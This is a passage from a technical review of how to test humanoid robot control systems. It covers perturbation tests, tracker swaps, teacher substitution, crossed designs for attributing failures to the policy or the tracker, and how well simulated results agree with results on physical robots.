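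A milder test widened the randomisation ranges by 10%. Success fell from 94.1% to 89.5% with domain randomisation and from 99.7% to 98.4% with the new method. Small losses are unsurprising because the training range covers about 91% of the widened range. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that domain randomisation copes well outside its training conditions, and would not expect its collapse with the springs.

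Changing the whole simulator is another way to include effects that nobody thought to randomise. In *HoRD*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a tracker in the IsaacLab simulator and tested it in Genesis, which calculates contacts and motion differently. Friction, masses and delays stay fixed within each training episode, so the tracker can infer them from the body's recent responses. They report success rates up to 14.2% higher than those of earlier methods under changed conditions. Like SIMPLE's presets, a new simulator changes many things at once, so a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

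### Implausible commands

All these tests change the world around a tracker but send it sensible commands. In a two-layer system, the high-level policy can also send bad ones. For example, if unfamiliar wallpaper makes the policy misjudge a sofa's position by half a metre, it may command the tracker to sit down over bare floor. Sitting is a familiar motion, but the tracker may never have received that command without a seat underneath.

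Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested bad commands separately in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*. They selected 136 recorded motions in which body parts pass through each other, a necessary support is missing, or the movement doesn't suit the robot's body. They compared their tracker with three others on these motions, ordinary flat-ground motions, and 150 motions involving terrain such as steps and seats. They also compared the trackers from fallen starting positions. The table gives success rates as percentages.

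| Tracker | Flat ground | Terrain | Implausible commands | Starting from a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 94.1 | 15.3 | 50.0 | 5.9 |
| HoloMotion-1 | 89.0 | 18.7 | 67.6 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid-GPT | 91.9 | 14.0 | 70.6 | 2.9 |
| GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 | 96.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 99.3 |
| GigaBrain-WBC-0.5, no terrain in training | 97.8 | 12.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 |

Success on flat ground does not reliably predict the results in the other columns. SONIC is the best of the three existing trackers on flat ground but the worst with implausible commands. A policy that often sends implausible commands might therefore do better with a tracker that scores slightly lower on flat ground.

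GigaBrain-WBC-0.5's lead on terrain comes from its training. None of these trackers senses the ground, and the last row shows that GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 does no better than the others when trained without terrain. It reached 81.3% because it had trained on similar motions from the same collection, with steps and seats that software had reconstructed from the recorded contacts. Training from fallen positions probably also explains much of the gap in the last column.

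The tracker has a filter for implausible commands. The network uses the robot's recent movements to predict which commands are likely to come next. If the actual command lies too far from the prediction, the filter pulls it back to the edge of the accepted region and keeps its direction. In one simulated example, the robot makes the turn in a spinning kick but leaves out the part that would have knocked it over.

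A stricter filter is safer but makes the tracker follow ordinary commands less closely. Tightening the limit from 3 standard deviations of the prediction to 1 raised success on implausible commands by 2.2 points, but it also raised the flat-ground tracking error from 76.6 to 123.3 millimetres. Even a limit of 3 may be strict. A command is a code of 64 numbers, and if the predicted spread were accurate, ordinary commands would typically lie about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ standard deviations from the centre. A tester should therefore log how often the filter changes commands that were fine.

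Cheng and colleagues note that the filter detects unfamiliar commands but not physical danger. Without a camera, it also can't detect that a chair is missing until the humanoid fails to make contact with it.

It is unclear what the 83.1% measures because the paper defines success in two ways. In the main text, a robot succeeds if it avoids falls and dangerous collisions. In the appendix, it must also keep its trunk close to the reference motion, but the paper doesn't say how close. This second rule would penalise the right response to an impossible reference. For example, if the recording shows someone sitting on a chair that is missing in the test, the robot has to depart from the recording to avoid falling. Survival is the more useful measure here, with tracking error reported separately.

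Tracking errors also depend on whether researchers count the time after a failure. Cheng and colleagues run every clip to the end and include the time after a fall. Harithas and colleagues stop counting when the robot first violates the height or orientation limits, so a robot that falls early is measured only over the opening seconds, when it was tracking well. The same tracker would usually have a larger average error under the first method.

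### Pushes during a box-carrying task

Real policies make less dramatic mistakes than a kick through the robot's own leg. *Workhorse* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common one. Its policy sends target positions for the torso, wrists and feet, and makes a new plan five times a second. Between plans, small errors accumulate and the targets drift, then jump back when a new plan arrives.

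Workhorse trains its tracker on such faults through command augmentation, in which the training commands drift by up to 10 centimetres and 10 degrees before jumping back. It trains the policy with a matching augmentation, which makes the recorded history of body positions drift as if the tracker had followed earlier plans imperfectly.

This test runs both layers together again. A simulated G1 has 120 seconds to place three boxes on a shelf without falling. In half the episodes, a 40-newton force pushes the pelvis in a random direction for one second, every 5 to 10 seconds. Each result below is a percentage of 100 episodes.

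| Version | Success, no pushes | Falls, no pushes | Success, pushes | Falls, pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77 | 1 | 64 | 15 |
| No command augmentation | 76 | 4 | 52 | 23 |
| No policy augmentation | 20 | 79 | 0 | 95 |
| Joint angles as commands | 54 | 1 | 42 | 4 |

Pushes lowered the full system's success by 13 points and raised its falls by 14. The number of episodes that failed without a fall hardly changed, going from 22 to 21. In HumanoidArena's lighting test, by contrast, the robot stayed upright in most of the additional failures. Counting falls can give a first hint of whether a change disrupted the robot's balance or its perception of the scene.

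The 15% fall rate is per episode. A full 120-second episode contains about 16 pushes, so the chance of a fall is about 1% per push. P-BFM's recovery rates are far below 99%, even though its strongest push has the same impulse. This doesn't show that Workhorse has better balance, because P-BFM's pushes are shorter and sharper, at least half of its ground is uneven, and a robot can fail its criterion without falling.

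Without command augmentation, success was almost unchanged in undisturbed episodes but 12 points lower with pushes. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and confirming a difference of that size would take about 260 episodes per version. The 8-point difference in falls could also be due to chance. Hu and colleagues say only that the augmentation "appears to matter mainly with pushes". A plausible explanation is that a push leaves the robot far from its planned position, so a tracker trained only on clean commands receives a command unlike those it was trained on.

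The evidence for the policy's augmentation is much stronger. Without the augmentation, the robot fell in 79% of episodes even when nobody pushed it. With the full system and the same tracker, it fell in 1% of episodes, so a high fall rate doesn't by itself mean that the tracker is at fault.

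## Finding which layer failed

When a robot fails a perturbed test, its developers must decide whether to retrain the policy or the tracker. Wang, Xie and colleagues designed HumanoidArena's visual, semantic and execution changes to isolate failures of perception, target recognition and whole-body movement, respectively. If the changes isolate these failures as intended, the type of change that lowers success should indicate which layer needs work.

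### Why an axis doesn't identify a layer

Placing the ball farther away in the execution test changes the policy's visual input as well as the movement it has to request. *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizontal field of view of HumanoidArena's head camera at about 106 degrees. At that angle, in an image 224 pixels wide, a standard football is about 9 pixels wide at 2 metres and about 8 at 2.25 metres.

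Bad light can cause the robot to misplace a foot. If the robot then falls, the fall looks like a tracker failure in the log, even though the problem began in the image.

HumanoidArena's own results mix the effects of the two layers. When the benchmark altered an item in the scene, the four policies trained and tested with TWIST2 lost an average of 3.3 percentage points, while the four with SONIC lost 13.9. The 10.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither tracker receives a camera image, and most of the altered items differ only in texture, so the trackers could hardly respond to the change directly. The policies trained on SONIC demonstrations may depend more on how the walls and doors look, or SONIC may turn the same visual mistake into a worse movement. The matched tests can't separate these explanations, because each tracker had its own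 demonstrations and trained models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge in their failure analysis that one episode can go through several kinds of failure. Testers therefore need a separate test to find the layer at fault, replacing one layer while keeping the other.

### Running a policy on another tracker

In a tracker swap, the tester takes a policy trained on demonstrations from one tracker and runs it, unchanged, on a different one. The adapter changes too. If $\pi_A$ is a policy trained with tracker $A$, the swap costs

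$$D_{\text{swap}} = J(\pi_A, A) - J(\pi_A, B).$$

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested all four policies with swaps in both directions, using 60 episodes per task and no other perturbation. The table shows success and fall rates, in per cent, averaged over the four policies.

| Task | TWIST2 policies on TWIST2 | Same policies on SONIC | Falls on SONIC | SONIC policies on SONIC | Same policies on TWIST2 | Falls on TWIST2 |
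|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 38.3 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 21.3 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| DoubleDesk | 10.8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 32.1 |
| P&PBox | 44.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 32.5 | 0.4 |
| OpenDoor | 55.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| SitSofa | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 60.0 | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| Boxing | 56.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 68.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| VisNavi | 20.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 29.6 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Average | 42.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 51.1 | 15.0 | 7.6 |

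Switching from TWIST2 to SONIC lowered the success rate by an average of 39.9 points, to 2%, and switching from SONIC to TWIST2 lowered it by an average of 36.0 points, to 15%. Success fell to zero in 22 of the 28 combinations of policy and task after the switch to SONIC, and in 9 of 28 after the switch to TWIST2. Both average drops are several times larger than those from changed lighting or altered items.

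The robots rarely fell, with fall rates averaging 1.36% after the move to SONIC and 7.56% after the move to TWIST2. At least 96% of episodes after the move to SONIC, and at least 77% after the move to TWIST2, ended with neither a success nor a fall. Robots running policies trained with TWIST2 fell less often on SONIC than they had on TWIST2 (6.9%), but they completed almost no tasks on SONIC. The main exception to the low fall rates is DoubleDesk, where the robots fell in nearly a third of episodes after the move to TWIST2.

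Each tracker works reasonably well with its usual policies, so the failure comes from the new pairing and doesn't show that either tracker is bad. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the policies partly specialise in the behaviour of the tracker they learned with, which is a fair reading.

### A swap also changes what the policy sees

It is tempting to treat a swap as a test of execution alone, with the same commands going to a different body controller. But the camera sits on the robot, so the commands don't stay the same for long:

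1. The policy requests a step towards the ball.
2. The new tracker carries out the step differently, perhaps with a shorter stride or more sway.
3. The camera ends up in a different place and at a different angle, and the joint readings differ too.
4. The policy receives an image and a body state unlike those in its demonstrations, so it requests a different movement from the one it would have requested on its old tracker.
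5. The new tracker carries out that request in its own way, and the difference grows.

In the notation used earlier for the adapters, with $o_t$ for what the policy observes,

$$u_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = g\big(s_t, \psi_g(u_t)\big),$$

and the next observation depends on how the robot moved in response to the joint targets $q_{t+1}$. Replacing $g$ changes the joint targets at once and the policy's later requests a moment afterwards. The drop in success contains both effects.

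The same problem arises one layer down. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a safety filter below TWIST2 and SONIC changed both the robot's movements and the states the tracker then had to handle.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the policy separately from the tracker. For each task, they took 1,000 observations from the TWIST2 demonstrations and 1,000 from the SONIC demonstrations, sampling ten evenly spaced moments per episode. They fed all 2,000 to the same Diffusion Policy and recorded the first action it produced for each. They plotted these 40-number actions in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. The actions often formed separate regions for the two trackers, especially in tasks with walking and contact. No tracker ran during this test, so the separation comes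 from the observations.

The plots are weaker evidence than they may look. t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so a wide gap could correspond to a few millimetres of trunk movement or to a different step. Wang, Xie and colleagues also warn that positions can't be compared between plots. Because the operators used different footholds with each tracker, even a policy that gave the ideal action for every observation could produce two clusters. The plots cover only Diffusion Policy and only the first of the 20 actions in each block.

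A useful control would be to split one tracker's demonstrations into two halves and plot them against each other, since a difference between trackers could not cause any separation there. Reporting the differences in physical units, such as centimetres of trunk shift, would also help.

A tester can examine the tracker separately by replaying recorded commands. The tester returns the objects to their starting positions from a successful TWIST2 demonstration and sends the recorded actions to SONIC. No high-level policy observes the scene, so a failure must come from execution. But a replay can't correct small errors as it goes, so some replays would fail even on TWIST2. The tester therefore needs to replay the demonstration on both trackers and compare the results.

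Training on demonstrations from both trackers removes much of the unfamiliarity. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained one Diffusion Policy on all seven tasks with both trackers, and it averaged 52.5% over what appear to be 60 episodes per task on each tracker. Separate Diffusion Policies trained on all seven tasks with a single tracker averaged 58.6% on TWIST2 and 46.7% on SONIC, for a combined average of 52.6%. So the 40-number format can work with both trackers with almost no loss in average score, at least for this policy. The other three policies scored 7 to 13 points lower when trained on both trackers than on one, but still far above the swap results.

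### Replacing the policy with a teacher

The opposite substitution keeps the tracker and replaces the learned policy with a teacher, a human operator or program known to be competent. If a good teacher also fails, retraining the policy is unlikely to be enough, because something below the policy limits the result. HumanoidArena accidentally provides an example, since the robot couldn't pick up the dropped hammer from the floor even when a human operator controlled it. Publishing how many attempts operators needed for each successful demonstration would extend this check to every task with little extra work.

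Lu and colleagues made the substitution systematically. In HITCH, a vision-language model controls a G1 by issuing one command at a time. A command can set pelvis height, torso lean, the path of each hand, and where to walk. The model can also pick a point in the camera image and receive its 3D position. A planner turns each command into a whole-body motion, which a tracker then follows.

The teachers are programs that issue the same commands. They can't read object positions from the simulator, so they must find and measure objects as the model does. Unlike the model, they have a map of what the robot's hands can reach in each posture, which they use to choose where to stand. Lu and colleagues ran the teachers for 240 episodes with each tracker, half on HITCH's own tasks and half on tasks from SIMPLE. They then kept the best tracker and removed some of the commands. The tracking errors in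 the table come from separate SIMPLE episodes in which every tracker followed the same motions.

| Setup | Hand error (cm) | Walking error (% of distance) | Teacher success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEFT, further trained on HITCH motions | 0.6 | 5 | 97.9 |
| HEFT | 0.9 | 11 | 94.2 |
| SONIC | 2.6 | 35 | 27.9 |
| AMO | 3.1 | 47 | 12.9 |
| Best tracker, no torso pitch or yaw | – | – | 67.1 |
| Best tracker, no palm orientation | – | – | 18.8 |

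Changing the tracker to SONIC while keeping the same teachers cut success from 97.9% to 12.9%. The hand errors of two or three centimetres matter less than the walking errors. SONIC covered 90% of the distance on forward walks, but only 39% on backward steps and 6% on sideways ones. The teachers use short sideways and backward steps to line the robot up with a table or door handle. When one of these steps falls short, the teacher commands another to correct the error, but that also falls short. The robot then reaches for an object that is too far away. SONIC also leaned the robot only 11 degrees when the motion required 34.

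The last two rows suggest a third possible cause of failure, the command format. Without control over the torso's lean and turn, the robot failed most attempts to pick things up from a low table or carry a box. Without control over the palms, it had trouble with grasps and door handles. The teacher and tracker were both good, but the teacher had no way to specify the necessary movement, so a tester who considered only those two layers would have wrongly blamed one of them.

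The 27.9% describes SONIC with these teachers and this planner, so it doesn't show that SONIC is a poor tracker in general. A teacher that turned around and walked forwards, which SONIC does well, might succeed far more often with it. Some of HITCH's postures are also rare in the human motion data used to train trackers. HITCH's model gets a new image of the scene only after a command finishes, so it can't correct a short step halfway through, as a HumanoidArena policy might with a new image every 0.4 seconds.

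When the tracker lets the teachers succeed almost every time, the remaining failures are easier to trace to the model. With the same tracker, the model succeeded in 51.1% of episodes on six SIMPLE tasks after training on HITCH's own tasks, and in 98.9% when the training also included ten examples of each SIMPLE task. When Lu and colleagues retrained the model without the ability to measure positions, the 51.1% fell to 2.8%. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in locating things and deciding what to do.

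HITCH's walking errors also suggest why HumanoidArena's robots failed differently when policies moved from SONIC to TWIST2 than when they moved the other way. An operator whose robot steps short will command a bigger step, and the demonstration records the exaggerated command. A policy trained on such commands with SONIC would overshoot on a tracker that carries out more of each command, and the robot might fall. A policy trained with TWIST2 would command smaller steps, so on SONIC the robot would stop short and stay upright. That would fit the results in DoubleDesk, where robots fell often in one direction and almost never in the other. This is only a guess, because neither study measured how much of a commanded step TWIST2 carries out. A tester could check by comparing commanded and actual trunk movement on both trackers.

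### Retraining the policy for each tracker

Wang, Han and colleagues compared trackers in a third way, by training GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 separately for each of five trackers (SONIC, AMO, HEFT, ALMI and ScaleBFM) on 50 demonstrations per task recorded with that tracker. They ran 20 attempts at each of five single-skill and five multi-step bathroom tasks.

Success ranged from 5% to 79% across the 20 combinations of policy, tracker and type of task. For GR00T N1.7 on single-skill tasks, ALMI gave the highest success rate, but the robot fell in more of the successful episodes with ALMI than with SONIC. SONIC used the least mechanical power during successes for both policies and both types of task, although other trackers often had higher success rates. The software records a fall whenever the robot's trunk drops more than 30 centimetres below its starting height, so a deep crouch counts as a fall,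 and some of the falls recorded in tasks with low fixtures may be deliberate.

Swapping the tracker under an existing policy tests whether that policy still works, which matters to an owner who doesn't want to collect new demonstrations. If a team is choosing a tracker for a new robot, it can instead train a new policy for each tracker and compare how good the policies get. A tracker can do badly when swapped in but well after retraining.

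A low score after retraining still has several possible causes. The tracker may control the robot badly, its command format may be hard to learn, or the operators using it may have recorded poorer demonstrations. Command formats range from 36 numbers for AMO to 78 for SONIC, and AMO's policies also receive different body readings.

The amount of data matters too. GR00T N1.7's average success rate on single-skill tasks across the five trackers rose from 33.0% with 10 demonstrations per task to 69.8% with 50. Success rose substantially with HEFT and ScaleBFM but barely with SONIC, which had started well, so the ranking of trackers changed. Someone who compared them with only 10 demonstrations might have rejected a tracker that needed 50. The runs with 50 demonstrations also had proportionally more training steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

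### Following one failure through its stages

Tests with swaps and teachers compare success rates over many episodes. A tester can also examine single episodes to find where each one went wrong. To do this, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide a task into stages. The table applies their stages to football, with a suggested measurement for each in the last column.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Possible measurement |
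|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | The robot walks the wrong way or loses the ball from view as it turns | Angle between the walking direction and the ball |
| Approach and alignment | It reaches the ball with its trunk or supporting foot in the wrong place | Position of the supporting foot relative to the ball |
| Posture before contact | It stays upright but never gets into a position to kick hard | Trunk tilt and swing-leg position just before the kick |
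| Contact | The kick is weak, off-centre or badly aimed | Speed and direction of the ball afterwards |
| Recovery after contact | It doesn't find the ball again, regain its balance or try again | Distance to the ball five seconds after a missed kick |

They add a sixth category for tracker swaps, in which a sensible command produces the wrong movement. They don't report how many failures belong to each category, so the scheme can be used to sort failures but doesn't show which kinds are most common.

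The tester should record the earliest stage that went wrong, because later failures often follow from it. A robot that plants its foot 30 centimetres from the ball will probably also kick badly, and counting both errors would make contact look like a separate problem. If changed lighting instead leaves the approach intact but weakens the kick, more demonstrations of walking to the ball are unlikely to help.

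Knowing the stage at which a task failed isn't enough to tell which layer caused the failure. The foot may land 30 centimetres from the ball because the policy commanded that position, or because it commanded 15 centimetres and the tracker missed. To find out, the tester needs a log of both the commanded and the actual movement. HITCH records both for every body part and gives them to the model, so that the model can detect when a crouch is shallower than commanded. In HumanoidArena, the tester would have to calculate the commanded foot position from the commanded trunk pose and joint angles.

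A large gap between the requested motion and the robot's actual motion doesn't always mean the tracker failed. As the tests with implausible commands showed, a tracker sometimes has to depart from a request to keep the robot upright. Repeating the request from a stable standing pose can help identify the cause. If the robot still can't carry it out, the request may be at fault.

### Correct plans that still fail

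*LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) scored planning and completion separately on a physical robot. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, had to reach a goal or move an object in a room where boxes could block the way. A fine-tuned language model chose each skill (walk or push), the object to push, and the position to aim for. Two learned low-level controllers carried out the skills. The planner received object positions from a motion-capture system, so camera errors did not affect the results.

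The planner chose the right sequence of skills in 44 of 45 trials, but the robot completed the task in only 34. It would be easy to blame execution for the ten trials with a correct sequence and a failed task. The descriptions of those trials support a more mixed account:

- In three, the pushing controller was at fault. It stopped short of the required accuracy once and drove the robot out of the room twice.
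- In one, the planner had the box pushed to a spot where it blocked the way to the goal.
- In six, the planner sent the robot to a position or heading from which the pushing controller worked unreliably.

A correct sequence of skills can therefore contain a bad target. The last group of failures can't be traced to a single layer. The pushing controller had learned to push mostly with the robot's left side, so it did badly when the planner put the object on the right. Jetti and colleagues point out that one could attribute this to the controller's narrow skill or to the planner's failure to account for it. Training the controller on more starting positions could fix the problem, as could training the planner to avoid the bad ones.

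Gu addressed this kind of mismatch in a humanoid by training the planner and the controller together. As reinforcement learning improved the planner, its commands moved away from those the controller had trained on, so Gu kept training the controller on the new commands. Gu reports that this gave better task success and more accurate movement than tuning either layer alone, which is consistent with the mismatch causing part of the loss in performance.

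### Crossing both layers with a perturbation

To measure that part, a tester can combine the substitutions with a perturbed test. Testing every combination of command source (policy or teacher), tracker ($A$ or $B$), and conditions (baseline or perturbed) takes eight tests.

If the policy had trained only with tracker $A$, moving it to $B$ could reduce its baseline success to nearly zero, as in HumanoidArena, leaving too little success to measure the perturbation's effect. Training one policy on demonstrations from both trackers avoids this and keeps the weights the same in every test.

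Suppose the robot has to pick up a box from a table, and the perturbation moves the box 20 centimetres farther back, so the robot must lean. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Commands from | Tracker | Baseline (%) | Box farther back (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Teacher | B | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Policy | A | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Policy | B | 70 | 10 | 60 |

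The teacher on tracker $A$ still succeeds in 90% of episodes, so the task remains feasible. Its 5-point loss roughly measures how much harder the task has become. The policy loses 20 points on the same tracker, and the 15 points beyond the teacher's loss are attributable to the policy. On tracker $B$ the teacher loses 30 points, and the 25 points beyond its loss on $A$ are attributable to tracker $B$.

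If the effects simply added up, the policy on tracker $B$ would lose $5 + 15 + 25 = 45$ points. It loses 60. Write $L(p, g)$ for the loss with commands from $p$ and tracker $g$, where $P$ is the policy and $T$ the teacher. As with two perturbations, the interaction is

$$I = L(P, B) - L(P, A) - L(T, B) + L(T, A),$$

which here is $60 - 20 - 30 + 5 = 15$ points. One way it could arise is that tracker $B$ leans less than requested, so the camera sees the box from an angle that the demonstrations don't contain. The policy then misjudges a box that it might have located correctly on tracker $A$. A teacher that measures the box's position would be less affected.

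Because the baselines differ, the calculation should be repeated with retention. The teacher keeps 95% of its success on $A$ and 67% on $B$, and the policy keeps 73% on $A$. If the effects multiplied, the policy would keep $0.73 \times 0.67 / 0.95 \approx 52\%$ on $B$, or a success rate of about 36%. The invented result of 10% is also well below 36%, so the interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

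The repair depends on the pattern. If the policy's share is large, demonstrations with boxes farther back are a good first step. If the tracker's share is large, the tracker needs training on deeper leans. If the interaction is large, it may help to collect those demonstrations on tracker $B$ itself, or to train both layers together as Gu did. If the teacher loses as much as the policy on both trackers, the change may have made the task harder, or the command format may not allow the required movement.

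An interaction takes many more episodes to measure than a simple drop, because it combines the uncertainty of all eight results. With 60 episodes per test, the 15-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 28 points. The margin would be about 17 points for the tracker's 25-point share and about 19 for the policy's 15-point share, so only the tracker's share would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting the interaction with 80% power would take about 420 episodes per test, or 3,360 in total. Pairing the starting positions across all eight tests could reduce that number.

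The design also relies on the teacher. HITCH's teachers tended to step sideways, which suited one tracker but not another, and a tester could easily mistake such a habit for a tracker fault. Running a second teacher with a different strategy would expose the habit. In a lighting test, a teacher that reads positions directly from the simulator should perform as well as it did before the change. If it performs worse, the software has changed something besides the lighting.

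HumanoidArena used part of this design. It ran perturbed tests with matched trackers and baseline tests with swapped trackers, but it did not perturb the swapped-tracker tests or run any tests with a teacher. Most of the missing swap tests would have shown little, since almost nothing succeeded even at baseline after the switch to SONIC. The policies trained on SONIC would be a better place to start, because on TWIST2 they still hit the boxing target in 47.9% of episodes and put the box on the shelf in 32.5%. Those rates are high enough to show whether changed lighting lowers success more with an unfamiliar tracker than with the matched one.

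## Checking simulated results on physical robots

The crossed test of policies, trackers and conditions would take 3,360 episodes. At two minutes per episode, including resets, one physical robot would need 112 hours. HUMANO's baseline and seven shifts would take about 670 hours for each policy.

A person also has to reset a physical scene after every attempt, and nobody can put a ball back in exactly the same spot each time. Falls can damage the robot. Wei and colleagues add that developers usually have to record new demonstrations and fine-tune a policy before they can test it on a humanoid. Even testing a robot arm carries some risk. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), operators stopped one policy's physical test after two trials because it might have damaged the robot.

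A simulated episode can take longer than a real one. SIMPLE's renderer produces about four images a second on one graphics processor, so rendering 20 seconds of robot time at 50 images a second takes about four minutes. But simulated episodes can start from identical conditions and run unattended overnight, on many processors at once.

### Level, order and loss

Someone deciding whether a robot will work in a kitchen needs the simulator to predict its success rate, while someone choosing between policies only needs it to rank them correctly. For a perturbed test, the simulator also has to predict how much the success rate drops. If turning a camera lowers success by 20 percentage points in simulation, it should lower it by about 20 on the robot. A simulator can be accurate on one of these measures without being accurate on the others.

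Researchers usually report the correlation between policies' simulated and physical success rates. Linear correlation (Pearson's $r$) is 1 when the policies' points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) compares only the order of the policies. Neither measures whether the simulated and physical rates are equal, so a simulator that doubles every success rate would still have a correlation of 1 by both measures.

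A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), gives more weight to serious mistakes in the order. Let $R_i$ be the physical success rate of policy $i$. If the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, the violation $V_{ij}$ is $|R_i - R_j|$, and otherwise it is zero. For $N$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j V_{ij}.$$

If the simulation ranks two policies in the wrong order, this number barely rises when their scores on the robot differ by one point, but rises a lot when they differ by 40.

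### Humanoid policies in both worlds

Wei and colleagues report a strong correlation between SIMPLE and reality, but their June 2026 preprint gives no coefficient. As support, they note that SIMPLE's ranking of policies resembles the ranking in earlier physical experiments with Ψ0. Their own paired test used only one policy, Ψ0, fine-tuned entirely on simulated data. It succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated and 8 of 10 physical attempts at picking up and placing an object, and in 10 of 10 simulated and 8 of 10 physical attempts at a handover. These results are encouraging evidence that the policy transfers to a real robot, but a test of one policy can't show whether SIMPLE ranks policies correctly.

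LocoManiLab and HUMANO each compared three policies in simulation and on a physical G1, with 20 simulated and 10 physical trials per policy and task. LocoManiLab's three tasks were opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk, and taking boxes off a conveyor belt. HUMANO's four tasks were picking up an apple, pushing a chair, putting a banana on a tray, and moving a basket. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

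| Benchmark and policy | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| LocoManiLab, XR-1 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| LocoManiLab, GR00T N1.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| LocoManiLab, Fast-WAM | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| HUMANO, GR00T N1.7 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| HUMANO, Ψ0 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| HUMANO, π0.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |

In both benchmarks, the policies rank in the same order in simulation and on physical robots. Simulated and physical scores nearly match in LocoManiLab but differ by about 30 points in HUMANO, even though the linear correlation between HUMANO's simulated and physical averages is 0.97.

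Much of the difference between the benchmarks probably comes from training. Wang, Han and colleagues trained each policy twice, once on simulated demonstrations for the simulated test and once on 50 real demonstrations per task for the physical test. Their comparison tests whether a training method works equally well in simulation and on a physical robot. HUMANO's policies learned from 40 simulated demonstrations per task and then ran on the robot, so the physical test was a changed condition for them. Their lower scores reflect both errors in the simulator and the policies' difficulty in adapting to real images and contacts.

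LocoManiLab's simulated and physical results also match closely partly because the conveyor task was scored more leniently on the physical robot. In simulation, the robot had to put all three boxes on the desk, while the physical robot only had to pick a box off the belt. This was the only task on which all three policies did better on hardware. Without it, XR-1 averages 92.5% in simulation and 75% on the robot, GR00T N1.7 averages 67.5% and 55%, and Fast-WAM averages 65% and 45%. Wang, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute rates directly.

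In HUMANO, the gap between simulated and real success depends heavily on the task. Averaged over the three policies, success at pushing the chair fell from 82% in simulation to 63% on the robot, while success at picking up the apple fell from 77% to 23%. The apple task was easier than putting a banana on a tray in simulation but harder on the robot. Grasping difficulty can't fully explain this, since the banana also has to be grasped. A developer who used the simulated results to decide which task needed more demonstrations would have given the apple task too low a priority.

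### What agreement on three policies is worth

Three policies can be ranked in $3! = 6$ orders, so a simulator with no relation to reality would reproduce the physical order one time in six. Two independent studies would both match by chance one time in 36. Matches in both are fair evidence that the simulators reflect real performance to some degree, but even a crude simulator should do better than a random order. A full match by chance would happen one time in 24 with four policies and one time in 120 with five.

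High linear correlations are also common with only three policies. If the simulated and physical rates were unrelated and normally distributed, the chance of a correlation above $r$ would be

$$P = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi},$$

which is about 8% for HUMANO's 0.97. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for three policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit, and its simulator never ranks two policies wrongly. Those results are good, but each correlation alone would arise by chance about one time in 20.

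Small samples make the rankings uncertain. On LocoManiLab's tasks, GR00T N1.7 had only two more successes than Fast-WAM in simulation (32 and 30 of 60) and two more on the robot (16 and 14 of 30). On the cup task, Fast-WAM led by one success in simulation, while GR00T N1.7 led by one on the robot. Even if HUMANO's measured rates were exactly right, repeating its simulated tests would give the same ranking only about half the time, and repeating its physical tests would do so slightly more often. The agreement between its simulated and physical rankings therefore depended partly on luck, even if the simulator is good.

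### Larger comparisons on robot arms

Comparisons with more trials mostly come from robot arms, which don't have to balance. The 2024 study mentioned above introduced SIMPLER (unrelated to SIMPLE), a set of simulated copies of physical arm set-ups. Its team tried to reduce mismatches in how the scene looks and how the arm responds to commands. They reported high linear correlations and low MMRV between simulated and physical results, including under changed conditions.

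*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results with those from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, where different laboratories test policies on physical robots. The linear correlation is 0.96 and the rank correlation is 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing tasks are also positive, but less certain because there were fewer physical episodes.

A good correlation can also hide a task on which the simulator fails completely. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and physical success on general object-handling tasks, for one policy trained only on real data. But the same policy did badly in simulation on three tasks that needed precision. For example, it put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of physical attempts and in none of the simulated ones. In the general tasks, the policy could make up for the simulator's errors by trying again, but mistakes in the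 precision tasks were harder to recover from.

Here the simulator underestimated performance on the physical robot, whereas HUMANO's overestimated it. In both cases, the policy did better in the environment it was trained in. The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on the training data as well as the simulator, and a correction measured for one policy may be wrong for another.

### Changed conditions on a physical humanoid

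LocoManiLab and HUMANO ran no perturbed tests on hardware. *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a G1 that had to find a bottle on the floor, squat, grasp it and lift it. A person recorded 350 demonstrations without a robot, in seven environments and with seven bottles, using hand-held grippers with cameras, and trackers worn on the body. The test used four new environments and six new objects, with five attempts in each environment. The robot succeeded in 14 of the 20 attempts.

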